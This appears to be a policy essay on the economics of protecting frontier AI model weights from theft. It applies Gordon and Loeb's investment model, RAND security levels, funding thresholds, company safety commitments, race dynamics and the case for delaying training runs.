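A standard economic model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm owns one set of valuable information, such as a customer list, and somebody attacks it with probability t. If the firm adds nothing to its existing security, an attack succeeds with probability v and costs the firm λ. With L = tλ, the expected loss is vL. If spending z lowers the attacker's chance of success from v to S(z, v), the expected net benefit is

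(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assumed diminishing returns, so each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves with this shape, they proved that the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss, and often much lower. On these curves, a firm that expects to lose $100 million should never spend more than about $37 million to prevent it.

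In one of the two families, the firm should also spend nothing extra on protecting its most vulnerable information. In an example where the potential loss L is $400,000, extra protection pays only if the vulnerability v is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Below that range the information is already fairly safe, and above it protection costs too much. Gordon and Loeb give the example of news that a firm wants to sell one of its businesses, which can leak through too many people to be worth guarding. An AI company's algorithmic insights are in a similar position, which gives some support to Brundage's advice to concentrate on protecting the weights.

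The 37 per cent figure is a poor guide to protecting weights from a state, though. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model, and a model that greatly speeds up AI research could be a national asset whose theft would be a catastrophic loss. They also assumed that each small purchase of security does some good, while noting that real firms often have to make a large purchase before they get any result. They left open whether the limit holds for every curve with diminishing returns. Others can exceed it, and the limit can fail badly when security has no effect until spending reaches a threshold.

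### When the best amount jumps

A threshold that isn't perfectly sharp gives an S-shaped curve, on which the first and last dollars avoid little loss and the middle ones avoid a lot. The table compares such a curve with one from Gordon and Loeb's first family, which has diminishing returns, for a company with an expected loss of $100 million. All figures are in millions of dollars. Spending z avoids a loss of 100z/(z + 25) on the diminishing-returns curve and 100z⁴/(z⁴ + 50⁴) on the S-shaped curve. The second formula is the ratio form of the contest function with a decisiveness of 4.

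| Spending | Loss avoided, diminishing returns | Net benefit | Loss avoided, S-shaped returns | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 0.2 | −9.8 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 5.9 | −19.1 |
| 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 68 | 73.1 | 5.1 | 77.4 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 78.3 | −11.7 | 91.3 | 1.3 |

With diminishing returns, the company should spend $25 million, or everything it has if it has less. With S-shaped returns, the best amount is about $68 million, far above the 37 per cent limit. A company that could raise only $40 million would lose about $11 million by spending it, so it should spend nothing.

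The best amount to spend also changes abruptly. On the same S-shaped curve, a company with an expected loss below about $88 million should spend nothing, and one with an expected loss just above that should spend about $66 million. Spending $20 million or $30 million is never best, whatever the expected loss. For a company that faces one attacker of known strength and pays for its defence alone, partial security is a waste of money. The curve is smoother for a company that is unsure how strong its attacker is or that faces many kinds of attacker.

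Companies don't bear the full cost of a theft, as Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, points out in a plan published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A threshold makes this problem more harmful. Suppose the company in the table bears only $60 million of the $100 million loss. With diminishing returns, it would spend about $14 million instead of $25 million. With S-shaped returns, it would spend nothing instead of $68 million.

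### Money that cannot finish the job alone

A charity or a small government programme can't pay for SL5 by itself, but it isn't the only party that might pay. What matters is the chance that its money completes the sum. If the project needs T, other parties will pay an uncertain amount X, the funder gives s, and success is worth B, then

expected return = P(T − s ≤ X < T) × B

A hypothetical project costs 100 units and is worth 100 if somebody finishes it, but nothing otherwise. A funder gives one unit. The table shows the expected return on that unit for several ranges of what the funder believes everyone else will pay, with each whole number in a range equally likely.

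| What others will pay | Chance that one unit is decisive | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 1% | 1 |
| 80 to 99 | 5% | 5 |
| 0 to 199 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0 to 49 | 0% | 0 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, one unit of spending has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive and success is worth 100 units, so the expected return is 1 unit, equal to the cost. Ten units would have a 10 per cent chance of being decisive and an expected return of 10. A small funder's expected return can therefore rise smoothly with spending even if the project has a sharp threshold. If success were worth 1,000 units, one unit of spending would have an expected return of 10.

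The argument fails in the last two rows, where the other funders fall too far short of the full sum for one more unit to make a difference. It also fails if the other funders are certain to pay the full sum anyway, or if the company cuts its own security budget by a dollar for every dollar it receives. An expected return of 1 is not a reason to give if the same unit would return 2 elsewhere, for instance in alignment research.

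Small sums may rarely complete anything at SL5. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a leader of an effort to make SL5 possible, says that SL5, unlike the levels below it, needs industry and government to work together. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. A gift of $10 million would be 0.05 per cent of a $20 billion project, and a legislature is unlikely to abandon such a project because it is $10 million short. A donor has a better chance of making a difference by influencing the decision whether to build, for example by paying for a prototype that answers an engineer's main objection. Nobody can calculate that chance with any confidence, but it doesn't have to be large to justify the gift.

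Attaching conditions to a grant can also help. On the S-shaped curve, the company that bears $60 million of the loss would be about $21 million worse off if it spent $66 million on security. A $21 million grant, conditional on the company paying the other $45 million, would be just about enough to change its decision. People outside the company would then avoid about $30 million of expected loss in total. The same $21 million would achieve almost nothing if it were spent on the defence without the company's share.

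### Spending that keeps its value

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company that wants SL5 has to do most of what SL3 and SL4 require. That work includes finding stray copies of the weights, cutting the number of people who can reach them and setting up two-person approval. A company that pays for it now won't have to pay again if it later goes further. On the S-shaped curve above, the first $40 million of spending avoids only $29 million of loss, but the next $28 million avoids $48 million. If one funder pays for the early part, the next funder therefore gets a much better return.

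Some early spending loses its value when a company moves to a higher level of security. The company may replace software restrictions with hardware ones, or find that it can't adapt an ordinary building to keep out eavesdroppers. It may also have spent money meeting the wrong standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares widely used security standards with what AI training needs and finds that none was designed for it. For example, they don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training to restart after a failure. A thief who takes a late checkpoint has more or less the whole model. FAI recommends starting from a demanding existing standard and adding controls for AI, such as tight restrictions on checkpoint storage and an isolated network for the tools that manage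 the machines. Most of that spending would keep its value at a higher level.

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a different use for early money. The task force, about 50 people from AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government, wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 in the coming years, and to activate it within three to six months of deciding to. Its first standard, from May 2026, therefore focuses on work with long lead times, such as building facilities, buying hardware and setting up the necessary organisation. The task force thinks companies need to start this work now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

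Without preparation, switching to SL5 would take much longer. Stein-Perlman estimates on AI Lab Watch that doing it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. If a company faced a 4 per cent risk of theft each month once its model became a top target, its chance of losing the weights would be 62 per cent over 24 months of catching up, but 22 per cent if preparation cut that to six months. Even if there is only a 50 per cent chance that the company ever needs SL5, preparing lowers the overall chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. A company that refused to train the model until it was secure would instead wait 18 months less.

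The preparation also doesn't slow research until the company switches SL5 on. Stein-Perlman suggests concentrating for now on work that AI won't speed up much, since AI may soon do other kinds of security work far faster. For example, this year's money is better spent on pouring concrete than on writing software that an AI could write next year. RAND applies similar reasoning to American AI policy as a whole. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its advice as spending money now to preserve options, because nobody knows which course will turn out best.

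But preparing for SL5 is useful only if companies then switch to it. Switching would slow a company down while its rivals carried on, so its managers would have a strong reason to delay. They might also recognise the need too late, since six months is a long time if models are improving quickly. The task force expects that, on the default path, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Money for preparation would do more good if there were also an agreement on what should trigger the switch.

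A company could also secure one site to a very high level and leave the rest of its operations as they are. Nevo proposes small government-backed pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Engineers would use the sites to test parts of an SL5 design, government customers would run sensitive work there, and a company that discovered after training that a model was dangerous could move it there in an emergency. This costs far less than securing every building, but it doesn't prevent theft before the move. If a state has a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the training site before then, the overall chance of theft is at least 40 per cent, even if the pilot site is perfectly secure. The company would also have to delete every other copy of the weights.

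In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether anyone could run a model for users at SL5. RAND's 2026 design for a secure data centre at least partly answers it, and the design came from a research organisation rather than an AI company's security budget. Research of this kind is probably the best use for a modest sum. A company that pays to develop a way to check software or detect tampered chips helps its competitors as much as itself, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. An outside funder can pay for the work once, and every company can use the result.

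Nevo's plan contains many projects of this type. Government specialists would audit the software that AI companies rely on, the defence research agency DARPA would fund automatic methods for replacing insecure code, and intelligence agencies would regularly attack important AI systems to find their weaknesses. He argues that each recommended action would improve security even if nobody carried out the others. That is convincing for the audits and test attacks, provided the companies fix the problems these uncover. It is less convincing for the feasibility study of an SL5 data centre, which protects nothing until someone builds one, or for a map of the supply chain, which only shows where the risks are.

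### Standards for the levels in between

Official standards are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies the main new threats. It is meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines. The draft covers only the computing environment (access, management, computation and storage) and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to related work. Many of the attack routes that only the strongest states can use lie in these omitted areas.

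Work on standards for SL3 and SL5 is also under way. The programme for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists talks by RAND's Jair Aguirre on an SL3 standard and by Thiergart on adapting existing standards for SL5, as well as a talk on a framework for a government standard.

An SL3 standard could be useful even if only SL5 matters. RAND's definitions are too vague for anyone to check whether a company meets them, and Stein-Perlman points out that a company can't prove its level to others even if it wants to. Companies therefore have reason to suspect one another of cutting corners. A standard that outside inspectors could apply would let each company agree to spend more if the others did too. Inspectors could learn to apply such a standard at SL3, where experts largely agree on the measures, before anyone tries it at SL5.

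### What the companies have promised

The leading companies' safety policies tie stronger security to more capable models. The table gives the versions that Stein-Perlman reviewed in 2025.

| Company | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About SL3 for models somewhat short of automating AI research | About SL4 once people are basically out of the research loop |
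| OpenAI | A "High" standard, which Stein-Perlman judged to be SL2 or slightly better | A "Critical" standard, to be defined later |
| Anthropic | A standard against most attackers, but not against states that target the company | A standard against states, to be specified later |

These policies fit Gordon and Loeb's model quite well. In it, the best amount to spend rises with the potential loss, and losing a more capable AI system is more serious. The policies make much less sense for a company that mainly fears one determined state. If SL4 would fail against that state, a company that moves from SL2 to SL4 and stops there pays for the upgrades but remains vulnerable to the attacker it fears most.

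The promises were also weak. DeepMind called its levels recommendations, and all three companies allowed themselves to relax their safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor went ahead without them. OpenAI's missing standard soon mattered. In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether models had reached such thresholds.

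Intermediate levels are easy to redefine. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and couldn't. He objects that many attackers can take over an employee's account, so a lab vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

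Under a stricter rule in its early policies, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it reorganised the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. One reason was that it might be unable to meet the higher levels by itself, since RAND had judged protection against the strongest states impossible for the time being. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps a section of industry-wide recommendations and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic therefore kept its partial protections and called on others to help with the rest, which is reasonable as long as they respond.

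### Whether stronger security feeds a race

A drawback of better security is that it could give governments more reason to race to build very powerful AI. It makes winning more valuable and losing worse, because the loser is less able to steal the winner's model. In an invented example, a stolen model is worth 60 to the state that built it and 40 to the state that stole it. If security prevents the theft, the model is worth 100 to the state that built it and the other state gets nothing.

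| Chance that the loser steals the model | Value of winning | Value of losing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Perfect security makes the outcome of the race matter five times as much. A government that would have accepted second place might now cut corners on safety, or attack its rival's data centres.

This objection is serious for SL5 but weaker for partial security. Keeping out criminals and terrorists doesn't change the difference between the two states, and protection that stops half of a top state's attempts raises that difference only to 60. Someone very worried about racing could therefore prefer SL3 or SL4 to SL5, contrary to the usual view that only the top level is worth having.

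Good security also has the opposite effect, because it protects a lead that a company could use for safety work. Security may encourage haste before anyone has a clear lead and caution afterwards. Which effect is larger depends on whether governments are already racing as hard as they can. If they are, higher stakes will do little to speed them up, and the leader will still benefit from security.

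### Holding back the model

If nobody can protect a model from the strongest states, a company could decide not to build it yet. Harjas (2026) argues for waiting in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. He says American companies justify their haste by the need to stay ahead of China, but China could steal an AI able to do superhuman research and erase their lead just when they needed it for safety work. He concludes that it makes no sense for America to let these companies advance the frontier until they can resist attacks by a state.

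Harjas relies partly on the break-ins by small security firms, which are weak evidence that a state could take the weights. His conclusion may still be right, because the record gives little reason to think that today's protections would stop the most capable states. The harder problem is how long the wait would last. Keeping a finished model in-house is no substitute for waiting, because an unreleased model is what a state would most want to steal.

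A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Let g be the number of months by which a rival trails, d the length of the delay, and k the chance that the company then keeps its weights. If a theft would wipe out the lead at once, and the rival doesn't slow down, then

expected lead = k × (g − d)

The chances in this table are invented. The two gaps match the range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives as the usual upper limit of the American lead over Chinese models.

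| Choice | Chance of keeping the weights | Expected lead if the rival is 12 months behind | If it is 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Wait six weeks | 30% | 3.2 months | 1.4 months |
| Wait six months | 50% | 3.0 months | None |
| Wait two years | 90% | None, the rival finishes first | None, the rival finishes first |

On these figures, waiting six weeks for a modest improvement in security is better than either building immediately or waiting for the best protection. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of keeping the weights by more than a seventh of its starting value against a rival 12 months behind, or by more than a third against one six months behind. If the chance starts at 20 per cent, it has to rise above about 23 per cent in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. The delay can therefore be worthwhile even if the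 company remains far short of SL5.

Waiting for full protection makes sense only if the rival waits too, or if the rival depends so heavily on copying American models that it would slow down anyway. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) accepts that the American lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. He values security mostly as one part of a larger plan, because even a perfectly protected company's lead would run out before it had made its models safe.

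Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed a higher standard than the company had at the time. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

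Anthropic was therefore willing to make a considerable sacrifice for a security improvement that could hardly have reached SL5 in six weeks. The delay gave it time for both security and alignment, so it didn't have to choose between them. The two don't always compete for the same resources, since a security engineer can't easily do alignment research, and both need time before the next model arrives.

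A delay at one company protects only that company's weights. If a competitor trains an equally capable model in the meantime and guards it less carefully, a state can steal that model instead. Anthropic would then have given up six weeks to its competitors without preserving any of America's lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay alongside proposals for rules that would also bind the other companies.
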